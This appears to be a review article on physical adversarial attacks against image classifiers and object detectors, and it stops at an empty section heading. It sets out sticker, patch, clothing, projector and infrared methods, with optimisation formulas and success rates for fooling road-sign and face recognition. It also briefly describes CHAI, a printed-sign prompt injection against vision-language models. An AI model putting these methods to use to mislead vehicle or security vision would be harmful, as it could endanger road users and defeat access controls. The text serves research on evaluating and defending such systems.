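# Physical Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers, With and Without Touching the Target

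## Physical attacks on image classifiers and what counts as touching the target

A physical adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change in the physical world that makes the classifier give a real object the wrong label. The attacker alters what the camera captures instead of editing the image file, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign, shining a pattern of light onto it, or interfering with the camera. Much of the research deals with road signs and faces, where a wrong label could misdirect a car or let someone past a face-recognition system.

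Physical attacks on image classifiers grew out of work on digital images. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, date the subject's beginning to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that a small, carefully computed change to an image's pixels could make a neural network mislabel it. Kurakin and colleagues then printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that a classifier still mislabeled them. Other researchers altered real objects with stickers, clothing and 3D printing, and some left the object alone and changed the light on it. Whether an attacker has to touch the object affects what access they need and what evidence they leave, but researchers define touching in several ways.

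### How a classifier arrives at a label

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes an image and picks one label from a fixed list. It computes a score for every label, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, the probability of label $g$ for image $x$ is

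$$p(g\mid x)=\frac{e^{\phi_g(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{q}e^{\phi_j(x)}}$$

where $\phi_g(x)$ is the score for label $g$ and $q$ is the number of labels. The classifier outputs whichever label has the highest probability.

Suppose a network with three labels gives a photograph of a stop sign a score of 4 for "stop", 3 for "yield" and 1 for "speed limit". The probability of "stop" is about 71 per cent. If an alteration lowers the first score to 3.2 and raises the second to 3.4, "yield" becomes the most probable label, at about 52 per cent. The sign does not have to look like a yield sign to a person. Since the probabilities always add up to one, a plain classifier assigns one of its labels to every image, including an image that shows nothing on its list.

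Unlike a classifier, an object detector has to find the objects in a whole scene. It returns a box around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence score. Some driving systems do this in one step, while others use a detector to find the signs and then a classifier to name each cropped region. A detector can miss an object altogether, which a classifier cannot do. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, call an attack that causes this a hiding attack. Wei and colleagues consider detectors harder to attack, partly because they use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. An attack that works on cropped photographs of a sign may therefore fail against a system that has to find the sign first.

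A perturbation is a change to what the camera records, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label. In digital work it is a set of numbers $\delta$ added to the pixels of an image $x$, and researchers usually cap its size so that people will not notice it. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems*, set three conditions for an adversarial attack: the classifier labels the original correctly, it labels the altered version wrongly, and a human labels both correctly. The third condition excludes changes that would also mislead a human driver, such as swapping a stop sign for a genuine speed-limit sign or putting a sack over it.

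Physical perturbations are generally larger than digital ones. A digital file can preserve a change of one or two brightness levels, but noise, blur and changing light will often obscure it in a camera image. For the same reason, attackers commonly optimise a physical perturbation for its average effect over many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions, a method called expectation over transformation.

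### From the light source to the label

The colours a camera records from a stop sign depend on the light falling on the sign and on how strongly its surface reflects each colour. Paint and stickers change the surface, while a projector changes only the light. A projector can add to the ambient light (all the light on the scene that the attacker does not control, such as sunlight, street lamps and headlamps) but cannot remove it, so the projected pattern has to be bright enough to show against it. The effect on the recorded colours also depends on the material, so the same pattern may work on a cardigan and do little on a shiny mug.

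The light reflected from the sign then travels to the camera and passes through its lens. An attacker could place a film or a free-standing object between the sign and the camera, or put a translucent sticker on the lens.

A camera's sensor collects light for a short period called the exposure time. Attackers can exploit two features of ordinary sensors. Many sensors have a rolling shutter, meaning they read the image row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice can leave bright and dark stripes across the picture. Sensors also respond to near-infrared light. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) puts the near-infrared range of typical sensors at 780 to 1,000 nanometres, while human vision stops at roughly 760. A filter can block that light, but according to Zimmer and colleagues, carmakers often leave it out because of its cost and because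 it makes the camera perform worse in the dark.

The camera then processes the raw readings into a finished picture, and attackers can target this step too. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed pulsed light at cameras so that the pulses fell unevenly across the exposures. On one home security camera, the merged picture came out darker than it did with no extra light. The classifier receives only the finished picture, with no record of these earlier steps.

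Wei and colleagues sort physical attacks by whether they act on the object, the camera, or the space between them. This classification is useful, but they describe rolling-shutter attacks as modifying the camera, when the attacker only modulates a lamp and the camera works as designed. An attacker who exploits a property of the camera this way doesn't need physical access to it.

### What the attacker wants and knows

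A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can do. Zimmer and colleagues use a fairly typical one. Their attacker wants a car to misclassify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, or the reverse. They assume that the attacker can project an infrared pattern onto the sign and that the car relies on cameras with no infrared filter. The attacker does not know the classifier's parameters, architecture or exact training data, but can feed it images and read the probabilities it returns.

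That last assumption gives the attacker more than it may seem to. The paper suggests that an attacker could use a debug interface, or could own the car and watch how the dashboard displays an altered sign. But a dashboard would normally show only a symbol, and probabilities are much more helpful for refining an attack step by step.

An attack is targeted if it aims at one chosen wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Targeted attacks are harder, and the difference matters for road signs because a stop sign classified as "speed limit 50" is more dangerous than one classified as something the car doesn't respond to. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) left untargeted attacks out of their projector experiments, reasoning that these only require turning up the strength of the perturbation. Their success rates therefore measure a harder task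 than untargeted rates from other laboratories.

White-box attackers have access to the classifier's parameters. They can calculate how each pixel affects each score and push the image in the most damaging direction. Black-box attackers lack that access, and here the vocabulary gets messy, because the term covers at least two procedures:

- The attacker queries the target classifier repeatedly and adjusts the perturbation according to its answers, as in Zimmer and colleagues.
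- The attacker designs the perturbation on a different classifier and hopes that it carries over. Gnanasambandam and colleagues did this when they computed patterns on one network and tested them on another.

An attack transfers when it succeeds against a classifier other than the one used to design it. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, call transfer attacks "grey-box", a term that Wei and colleagues reserve for attackers who know a network's structure but not its parameters. The pulsed-light attack on merged exposures is black-box in a third sense, because it targets the camera's output and needs no classifier. Readers can therefore infer little from "black-box" alone about the attacker's knowledge or access.

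### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of trials that end in the wrong label. Both halves of that fraction vary between papers.

Wei and colleagues take the objects that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and calculate the share it mislabels under attack. Guesmi and colleagues calculate the share of all adversarial examples that receive the label the attacker wanted. For example, a classifier might label 90 of 100 photographs of signs correctly without an attack. Under attack, it labels only 45 of those 90 correctly, still gets the other ten wrong, and gives 30 of the 100 the attacker's chosen label. The success rate is 50 per cent by the first formula and 30 per cent by the second. Counting every wrong label, including the ten that were wrong before the attack, would give 55 per cent.

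In the main projector experiment by Gnanasambandam and colleagues, each trial was an attempt to make the classifier assign one chosen label to one object, and 31 of 64 trials (48 per cent) succeeded. But the trials involved only four objects. The attack succeeded in all 16 trials with the cardigan and in 3 of 16 with the teddy bear, so a different choice of objects could have made the overall rate much higher or lower.

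For video the usual unit is the frame. Domeke and colleagues give two figures for the same home security camera that show how much hangs on this. Their pulsed light caused extreme darkening in 33.7 per cent of frames, yet it set off the camera's built-in low-visibility response in 10 trials out of 10, against none under steady light or randomly timed flashes. A third of frames was apparently plenty. (Neither figure counts wrong labels, so they are not attack success rates in the strict sense, but the problem of units is the same.)

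For a car, the natural unit would be the whole drive past a sign, and the share of misclassified frames does not determine whether the car misreads the sign on that drive. Suppose 40 of the 100 frames on an approach carry the wrong label. If they are scattered, a system that takes a majority vote over the approach would still read the sign correctly. If they are the last 40 and the system gives most weight to recent frames, it would misread the sign. A system that keeps a sign in memory after recognising it once might ignore every later error. Frames from one approach also resemble each other closely, so a thousand of them are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate drives. Zimmer and colleagues did test from a moving vehicle, at up to 30 kilometres an hour, and report success rates of "up to" 100 per cent across their physical tests, which describes the best condition but gives little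 information about the typical one.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, states that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models or objectives. This matters when comparing attacks that touch the target with attacks that do not, because the two groups usually also differ in the attacker's knowledge and goal.

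### Where the line between invasive and non-invasive runs

Gnanasambandam and colleagues write that most earlier physical attacks are "invasive in the sense that they need to touch the objects", and give a painted stop sign, a coloured shirt and a 3D-printed turtle as examples. Their own attack is non-invasive because it uses a projector to change how the object appears without touching it.

Even these examples only loosely involve "touching" a target. Athalye and colleagues manufactured a new turtle, rather than altering an existing one, with a surface pattern that made a classifier label it a rifle from many angles. An invasive attack is therefore better described as one that alters, covers, replaces or builds the target object.

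Surveys that distinguish invasive from non-invasive attacks draw the line differently. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, classify an attack as invasive if it requires modifying the target object. Stickers, vehicle paint, and worn hats, glasses and clothes are therefore invasive, while shadows and lasers are not. Fang and colleagues include manipulation of the imaging device among non-invasive attacks, such as putting a sticker on the lens or changing the camera's zoom. They also list projectors as device manipulation, which is somewhat odd because a projector aimed at a sign does nothing to the camera.

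They also make stealth part of the definition. They say invasive attacks cover the target with opaque material that attracts attention, while non-invasive ones hide the perturbation well. But in their own table, they mark 15 of the 22 optical attacks as perceptible. Those 15 do not include the projector attack by Gnanasambandam and colleagues, who themselves conclude that its light cannot be made unnoticeable. A green laser beam across a sign may well be easier to spot than a small patch of dirt-coloured paint. Contact and visibility are separate properties, so it seems a mistake to infer one from the other.

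Guesmi and colleagues describe a physical attacker as one who controls the surroundings but does not touch the internal sensors, memory or data pipeline of the victim's system. Yet they list camera manipulation as a physical attack, along with sound signals that disturb the camera's sensor readings, and at least some camera manipulation seems to break their rule.

Irshad and colleagues use the newer terms "contact-based" and "contactless", and place rolling-shutter attacks in the contactless group. Their own method computes a pattern of damage for a road sign that looks like rust, cracks or peeling paint, and they present such damage as emerging passively over time. Real weathering has no attacker, though, and a computed pattern requires contact because somebody has to put it on the sign.

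Four cases test any definition.

A sticker on the camera lens leaves the target untouched, so Fang and colleagues class the attack as non-invasive. That label alone omits the attack's most demanding requirement, which is access to the victim's camera. On a private car, the camera may be harder to reach than a sign on a public road.

Kühr and colleagues attached a rotating display to the front of a traffic sign. The display perturbs the image with infrared light, and its spinning blades barely obscure the sign when the lights are off. But the attack is invasive, because the attacker has to go to the sign and mount the device. The paper calls the attack "remote" because the attacker needs no access to the vehicle, and it describes sticker attacks as remote in the same sense. The same display on its own stand, clear of the sign, would leave the target untouched. Zimmer and colleagues exploit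 the same sensor weakness non-invasively, by projecting an infrared pattern from the roadside.

**A printed patch beside the target.** Brown and colleagues designed a patch that makes a classifier output "toaster" when it appears anywhere in the picture, even if the original object is still clearly visible. The attacker doesn't touch the object or use special light or a camera trick. By Wang and colleagues' test this attack would be non-invasive, but it is much closer to a sticker in how it is made and how conspicuous it is. The picture also now contains two objects, and a classifier can give it only one label, whereas a detector could put a box around each. The patch is therefore best treated as a separate category, an added object.

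**Clothing.** In these attacks, the attacker is also the target. A patterned shirt changes the wearer's appearance, so it is invasive by the usual definitions, but wearing it involves no trespass and the wearer can take it off. Shining infrared light onto one's own face would be non-invasive, and it requires no more permission than wearing the shirt. The distinction between invasive and non-invasive is therefore of little use in judging how risky these attacks are to carry out.

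The most workable usage lets "touching" refer to the target object only, and states contact with the camera separately.

| Attack | Contact with the target | Contact with the camera | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint or stickers on a sign | Yes | No | Invasive |
| Patterned shirt on the attacker | Yes, the attacker's own body | No | Invasive |
| Infrared display mounted on a sign | Yes | No | Invasive |
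| Pattern projected onto an object | No | No | Non-invasive |
| Flickering lamp and rolling shutter | No | No | Non-invasive |
| Pulsed light aimed at a camera | No | No | Non-invasive |
| Translucent sticker on the lens | No | Yes | Non-invasive, with camera contact |
| Printed patch beside the target | No | No | Added object |

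## Experiments with stickers, clothing and printed objects

Most attacks with stickers, clothing and printed objects are invasive because they alter or build the target. The founding experiments date from 2016 to 2018, and their designers all faced the problem that a pattern effective in one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves.

### Why a pattern for one view fails at another

A toy classifier whose input is a row of four grey pixels shows how camera movement can defeat an attack. Its score for "stop" falls when the first and third pixels get brighter and when the second and fourth get darker. An attacker adds +10, −10, +10, −10, which lowers the score by 40 in total. If the camera then shifts sideways by one pixel, the pattern arrives as −10, +10, −10, +10 and the score rises by 40. If the camera instead moves back until each pixel covers two of the old ones, the bright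 and dark changes cancel out and the attack has no effect. Real networks are much more complicated, but fine-grained patterns are fragile in a similar way.

A standard digital attack looks for an image $x'$ close to the original $x$ that gives the attacker's chosen label the highest probability, and it considers only that one image. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaced the single image with an average over many views and named the method expectation over transformation. Their objective is

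$$\arg\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\rVert_2\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the range of conditions the attacker expects, $t$ is one set of conditions drawn from it, and $t(x')$ is the altered object as a camera would record it under those conditions. $P(y_t\mid t(x'))$ is the probability of the attacker's label $y_t$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

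The logarithm gives the most weight to views where the attack is failing. Raising the target's probability from 1 to 2 per cent in one view counts as much as raising it from 40 to 80 per cent in another.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses the ranges to cover, such as rotation, distance, brightness and camera noise.
2. A program draws a batch of random conditions from those ranges and simulates how the current pattern would look under each.
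3. The classifier scores every simulated view, and the program calculates how each part of the pattern should change to raise the target's score.
4. The program averages those changes over the batch, takes a small step in that direction and keeps the colours within the valid range.
5. It draws new conditions and repeats.

The third step requires white-box access to the classifier and a simulation that the program can trace backwards, from the pixels in the view to the pattern on the object. Tracing backwards is easier than it sounds for a solid object because, once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of the colour values at points on the object's surface, plus a constant.

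In the four-pixel example, the fine pattern lowers the score by 40 in one position and raises it by 40 in the other. If both positions are equally likely, the average change is zero, so the pattern does not help the optimiser lower the score. The effect of a broad patch of brightness or colour changes much less when the patch shifts by a pixel, so it tends to remain after averaging. Athalye and colleagues observed that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, which makes the attack more visible. The method does not guarantee that the attack will work in conditions outside the chosen range.

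They first tested it in simulation on 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. They randomly varied each photograph's size, rotation, brightness, noise and position 1,000 times, and the classifier gave the target label 96.4 per cent of the time on average. The variations came from the same ranges used in the optimisation, so this is close to a best case.

### Printable colours and a limited area

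A pattern for a real road sign has to stay on the sign and use colours that a printer can reproduce. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built both requirements into their objective:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

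The perturbation is $\delta$, and $M_x$ is a mask with ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros elsewhere. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The last term is the average error $J$ between the output of the classifier $f_\theta$ and the attacker's label $y^*$, taken over many images $x_i$ of the sign. $T_i$ rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each image.

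The non-printability score (NPS), which Sharif and colleagues introduced for their eyeglass attack, penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies together the colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce. The product is zero if the colour exactly matches a printable one, and it grows as the colour gets further from all of them.

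The mask also helps disguise the attack. Eykholt and colleagues first let the program change the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured a few concentrated changes, to see where those changes gathered. They then placed a mask over those regions and shaped it like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

The two groups disagreed about where the sampled views should come from. Eykholt and colleagues combined simulated changes with real photographs of the sign, because they thought simulation alone could miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing the photographs takes a lot of work for each new object, and that the approach doesn't extend to solid shapes. They also didn't use a printability term. Because the colours of their 3D printer varied from one print to the next, they treated colour error as one more random condition to average over.

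### The founding experiments on classifiers

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a standard image classifier label it "rifle", and a baseball with a pattern designed to produce the label "espresso". They took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and gave the correct label in 2. For the baseball, the figures were 59, 31 and 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. The classifier labelled prints without the patterns correctly every time.

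These results provide strong evidence for rotation and lighting but much less for distance, because the simulated camera's furthest position in the optimisation was only 20 per cent further away than its nearest. A car approaching a sign covers a far wider range of distances.

Eykholt and colleagues trained two road-sign classifiers, one on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. To attack the American classifier, they printed a full-size stop-sign poster with a faint pattern and made black and white stickers for a real sign. They wanted the classifier to label the altered signs "speed limit 45". They photographed the signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted a trial only if the classifier labelled a clean sign correctly from the same position.

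The poster and a set of abstract rectangular stickers both succeeded from all 15 positions, and stickers arranged as graffiti lettering succeeded from 10. Some successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37 per cent and "stop" 31 per cent. Abstract stickers designed for the German classifier produced the intended "speed limit 80" from 12 of the 15 positions.

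They then drove towards the signs at up to 20 miles an hour, filming from the car with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. Against the American classifier, the poster succeeded in all of the sampled frames and the abstract stickers in 84.8 per cent. The stickers for the German classifier succeeded in 87.5 per cent of frames.

In both kinds of test, the researchers cropped the images to the sign by hand before classification. When they cropped the sticker images semi-randomly instead, keeping most of the sign in view, targeted success averaged 70 per cent on the American classifier and 60 per cent on the German one. The rates for any wrong label were 90 and 100 per cent respectively. Careful cropping evidently helped the attacker get the chosen label, but even without it the classifiers rarely labelled the sign "stop".

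In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used expectation over transformation to design a printable patch that would make a classifier output "toaster". The classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. After they put the patch on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. The pattern doesn't depend on the scene, so one person could design a patch and share it online for others to print. This makes the attacker's job much easier than with a sticker designed for a specific sign, although one demonstration doesn't establish how often the patch works in other scenes.

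In 2016, Sharif and colleagues designed eyeglass frames to attack face recognition. The attacker collected photographs of their own face and computed one frame pattern that worked across the whole set, to make the system identify the attacker as a chosen other person. This is a form of averaging, but over a narrow range, because according to Athalye and colleagues the photographs were all head-on portraits from a single viewpoint. That is less of a limitation at a door camera, where people stand still and face forward, than it would be on a road. The frames also had to be made for a particular wearer.

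### The 2017 objection

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that a moving camera would defeat physical attacks. They altered images of stop signs with three standard digital methods, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. To calculate the destruction rate, they took the altered images that had fooled the network as digital files and measured the share that it recognised correctly once printed and photographed.

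For one iterative method aimed at YOLO, a widely used object detector, the destruction rate rose from 32 per cent at 0.5 metres to 86 per cent at 1.5 metres. But a cruder method aimed at a classifier did better from further away, with its destruction rate falling from 70 to 22 per cent, which the researchers attributed to its coarser pattern. They concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance and weakens at shorter or longer ones.

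They also made larger altered prints, still smaller than a real stop sign, attached them to a real sign and drove towards it with YOLO running in the car. In one drive, YOLO misidentified the sign as a sports ball in two frames. Otherwise, it detected the altered prints about as well as the unaltered ones. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would therefore have recognised the sign.

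The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the title. All three attack methods optimised the perturbation for a single image, so the results show that patterns made for one view fail at others. Expectation over transformation was meant to solve this problem. The paper left open whether a pattern could work from most viewpoints. For classifiers, the turtle and the road-sign stickers soon showed fairly convincingly that one could.

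The group's next paper made a better argument. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of Eykholt and colleagues' altered signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. (The paper gives no detection rates, on the grounds that the effect was too obvious to need a significance test.)

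Lu and colleagues attributed this to the cropping. If someone crops each image tightly around the sign and resizes it to 32 by 32 pixels, a sign 40 feet away fills the frame as much as one 10 feet away, so most of the effect of distance is gone before the classifier gets the image. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and that box is imprecise. Researchers commonly accept a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size that sits a quarter of a sign's width too far to one side scores 0.6 on that measure and passes. An adversarial pattern would have to keep working despite shifts of that size, as well as other variations in the image.

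They went too far in saying that an attack on a road-sign classifier is of no interest in itself, since some driving systems do use a classifier on regions that a detector has cropped. Their test also couldn't distinguish between two explanations for the stickers' failure on YOLO. Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers for a small sign classifier, so the stickers might have failed because of how detectors are structured, or simply because they transferred poorly to a different network. Separating the two explanations required a pattern designed for a detector from the start.

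### Replies on detectors

Several groups did so within months. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), a short first reply from Eykholt's group, reported stickers that fooled YOLO, but it did not disclose the algorithm.

Three of the four objectors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, also tried such attacks themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They optimised a stop-sign pattern over frames from 12 videos and inserted it digitally into new videos, where Faster R-CNN almost always missed the sign. On printed signs, two of their three patterns made little difference. The third was so extreme that the sign looked plainly wrong, and Faster R-CNN detected it in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby. The ordinary sign was smaller, so the comparison, if anything, understates the attack's effect. Patterns confined to a small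 part of the object worked only occasionally on stop signs and never on faces. Lu and colleagues suggested that the detector's step of drawing a box around the object acts as a kind of natural defence.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) achieved a targeted attack on Faster R-CNN. This detector proposes many overlapping regions that might hold an object and then classifies each, so it can have several chances to recognise a single sign. The researchers averaged the classification error over all the proposed regions as well as over the simulated views. They changed the red part of the sign but not the white lettering, because people notice colour changes more on light surfaces. In indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet, their more conspicuous design made the detector report a person instead of a stop sign 87 per cent of the time. The attacker needed white-box access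 and a complete replacement face for the sign.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, went back to hiding the sign. YOLO v2 divides an image into a grid of 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, and the sign goes undetected only if every one of those boxes scores "stop sign" below the detector's threshold. Their objective therefore lowers the single highest stop-sign score anywhere in the image:

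$$J_d=\max_{i,k}\;p_{i,k}$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the stop-sign score of box $k$ in cell $i$. During optimisation they placed and rotated the sign at random, because their early patterns stopped working when the sign moved within the image. They also replaced the penalty on the size of the change with one on differences between neighbouring pixels. This gave smoother patterns that worked from further away, as the four-pixel example would suggest.

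The patterns were designed with full access to YOLO v2, and similar footage was then run through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the attack transferred. Each trial is one video frame, and the attack succeeds if the detector finds no stop sign in that frame.

| Setting | Pattern | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
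| Indoors | Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Outdoors | Poster | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Outdoors | Stickers | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The YOLO results contradict the claim that nobody could fool a detector with a physical pattern. The transfer results are more mixed, particularly for stickers outdoors, the most realistic combination in the table. Even 18.9 per cent may overstate the stickers' effect, since Eykholt and colleagues counted every frame without a detection as a success and did not report how often the detector missed a clean sign. Detectors sometimes miss clean signs too, and in Lu and colleagues' first study, YOLO detected the unaltered prints in only 28 per cent of photographs from 1.5 metres. The version of Faster R-CNN in the sticker test also reported only objects it scored at 80 per cent or more, which makes hiding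 a sign easier.

The same paper introduced the "creation attack", in which stickers on a wall or cupboard made YOLO detect stop signs that weren't there. This happened in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video.

Other attacks on detectors use patterns that people carry or wear. Thys and colleagues designed a printed patch to hide the person carrying it from a person detector, and Xu and colleagues put such patterns on T-shirts. Cloth is harder to use than a sign because it folds and stretches as the wearer moves, so the simulated conditions must include those deformations too. *Talk Proposal* (2019), a short text on testing such attacks in a driving simulator, reports that Chen's group also confined a ShapeShifter pattern to the printable area of a T-shirt. It describes repeated rounds of designing, making and testing before the group's physical attacks worked. Published success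 rates describe the finished designs, so they leave out much of the attacker's effort.

### What indoor photographs and short drives can establish

With a fixed camera, researchers can photograph the clean and altered objects from the same spot and attribute any difference in the classifier's output to the pattern. Such a difference is good evidence that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed. But the overall success rate depends on which camera positions the researchers chose. Five of the 15 positions in Eykholt and colleagues' sign tests were 5 feet from the sign. A car at 20 miles an hour covers 5 feet in under a fifth of a second, so it should have reacted before getting that close.

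A drive covers the distances in between and adds motion and changing daylight, but the early drives were few, slow and straight. Eykholt and colleagues based the 87.5 per cent figure on two consecutive recordings, which are very weak evidence of how results vary between days or cars.

Range matters even more for the dispute with Lu and colleagues, who argued in part that a car would recognise the sign from far away, before the pattern became clear enough to do harm. Eykholt and colleagues could not test this because they began their detector recordings 30 feet from the sign, about one second away at 20 miles an hour. They acknowledged that at long range, in poor light or at sharp angles, the camera picks up only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering, and the attack fails. An attacker might still succeed if the car's software gives more weight to recent frames or doesn't detect distant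 signs reliably, but none of these experiments included that software.

Eykholt and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, tested a recognition network on recorded images, so neither experiment showed a car failing to brake. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines the difference between fooling a detector and changing what a vehicle does. Later researchers have also tested sticker attacks on commercial cars.

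### Edge patches, generated designs and printed instructions

By 2025, fooling a recognition network with a printed pattern was no longer very novel. Researchers put more effort into making the patterns look ordinary and getting them to transfer.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put the perturbation around the edge of a traffic sign. They argue that drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle, so a patch there is easy to notice, and that a sticker may have to stay in place for a long time before it has any effect. Their method uses a segmentation program to find the sign's border and a neural network to generate a patch for it. Training rewards patches that match the sign's colours and textures. They tested printed versions from several distances and angles and report success rates of up to 90 per cent.

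The targets were classifiers, so the 2017 argument about cropping still applies. It may matter more here, because a detector that draws its box slightly too tight would cut off part of the patch before the image reached the classifier.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, a later form of the 2018 creation attack. DiffSign uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, to produce a design that looks like a logo or graffiti to people but that a detector identifies as a particular traffic sign. The attacker could print the design on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle, without tampering with a real road sign.

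The design must fool the classifier without looking to people like the sign it imitates. An earlier text-to-image method often left the word "STOP" or a speed-limit number in the picture, and 68 per cent of participants in a user study took its output for real traffic signs. Pictures that also fool people don't meet the usual definition of an adversarial example. DiffSign filters out such sign features during generation and optimises the main object instead of the background.

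Ma and colleagues report an average physical success rate of 83.3 per cent across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and sign types. They also report 97 per cent on the sign-recognition systems of two commercial car brands, which would be a large advance on the transfer rates of 2018. Text-to-image models have learned some signs much better than others. In one comparison, attacks that relied on what the model had already learned succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time for stop signs and 14.6 per cent for Chinese speed-limit signs. The researchers added ways to steer the image's style with reference pictures or written prompts, partly to close this gap.

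A car that detects a sign that isn't there also poses a different danger from one that misses a hidden stop sign, because it may brake suddenly in fast traffic. In the researchers' system-level tests, DiffSign caused needless emergency stops every time.

Attackers can also use printed words against machines that rely on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. In CHAI, an attack published in 2025, the attacker puts up a sign that anyone nearby can read, with wording that the model follows as an instruction. The model may identify every object in the scene correctly and still do what the attacker wants, so counting wrong labels would not measure the attack's success.

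## What theory says projected light can do to an image

A sticker can be any colour that a printer can reproduce, but the surface and the ambient light restrict what a projector can do. Gnanasambandam and colleagues put these limits into equations that an attacker can use to calculate, at least for a simple classifier, whether any projected pattern could change the label. They built on a method from *Making One Object Look like Another* (Grossberg, Peri and colleagues, 2004), which uses a projector and a camera to give an object a chosen appearance.

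### The projector-camera model

The image that the camera records is

$$\mathbf{g}=\mathbf{V}\,\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{f})+\mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the picture the computer sends to the projector, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.

$\mathcal{M}$ is the projector's response, the amount of light it emits for each input value. This amount is not proportional to the input. If the response were $f^{2.2}$, for example, an input of 0.5 would produce only 22 per cent of full brightness. Each projector has its own response curve, which does not depend on the scene.

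$\mathbf{V}$ describes what happens to the light between the projector and the finished picture. It contains a separate colour-mixing matrix for every pixel $x$:

$$V^{(x)}=\begin{bmatrix}V_{RR}&V_{RG}&V_{RB}\\V_{GR}&V_{GG}&V_{GB}\\V_{BR}&V_{BG}&V_{BB}\end{bmatrix}$$

The entry $V_{RG}$ is how much green projector light raises the camera's red reading. It is rarely zero, because the colour filters in projectors and cameras overlap. The entries also depend on how strongly that point of the object reflects each colour, how much of the projector's light reaches it and the camera's exposure. On the red part of a stop sign, the green and blue entries are small because red paint absorbs most green and blue light.

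The last term, $\mathbf{b}$, is the ambient offset, which is what the camera would record if the projector emitted nothing.

To estimate $\mathbf{V}$, the researchers photograph the object twice and change only the red projector light in between. The ambient light is the same in both pictures, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the effect of the red light. They do the same for green and blue. Measuring $\mathcal{M}$ directly would take 256 pictures, one for each input level, but since the curve is the same at every pixel, they can spread all the levels across a single picture, and the whole calibration takes six pictures.

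In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) instead shone 27 colours onto a stop sign and trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the surface colour and the projected colour. Their network gives the same prediction for any two points with the same surface colour, while $\mathbf{V}$ lets every point respond differently. The difference probably matters little on a flat sign, but more on an uneven surface such as a crumpled cardigan.

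### The feasible set

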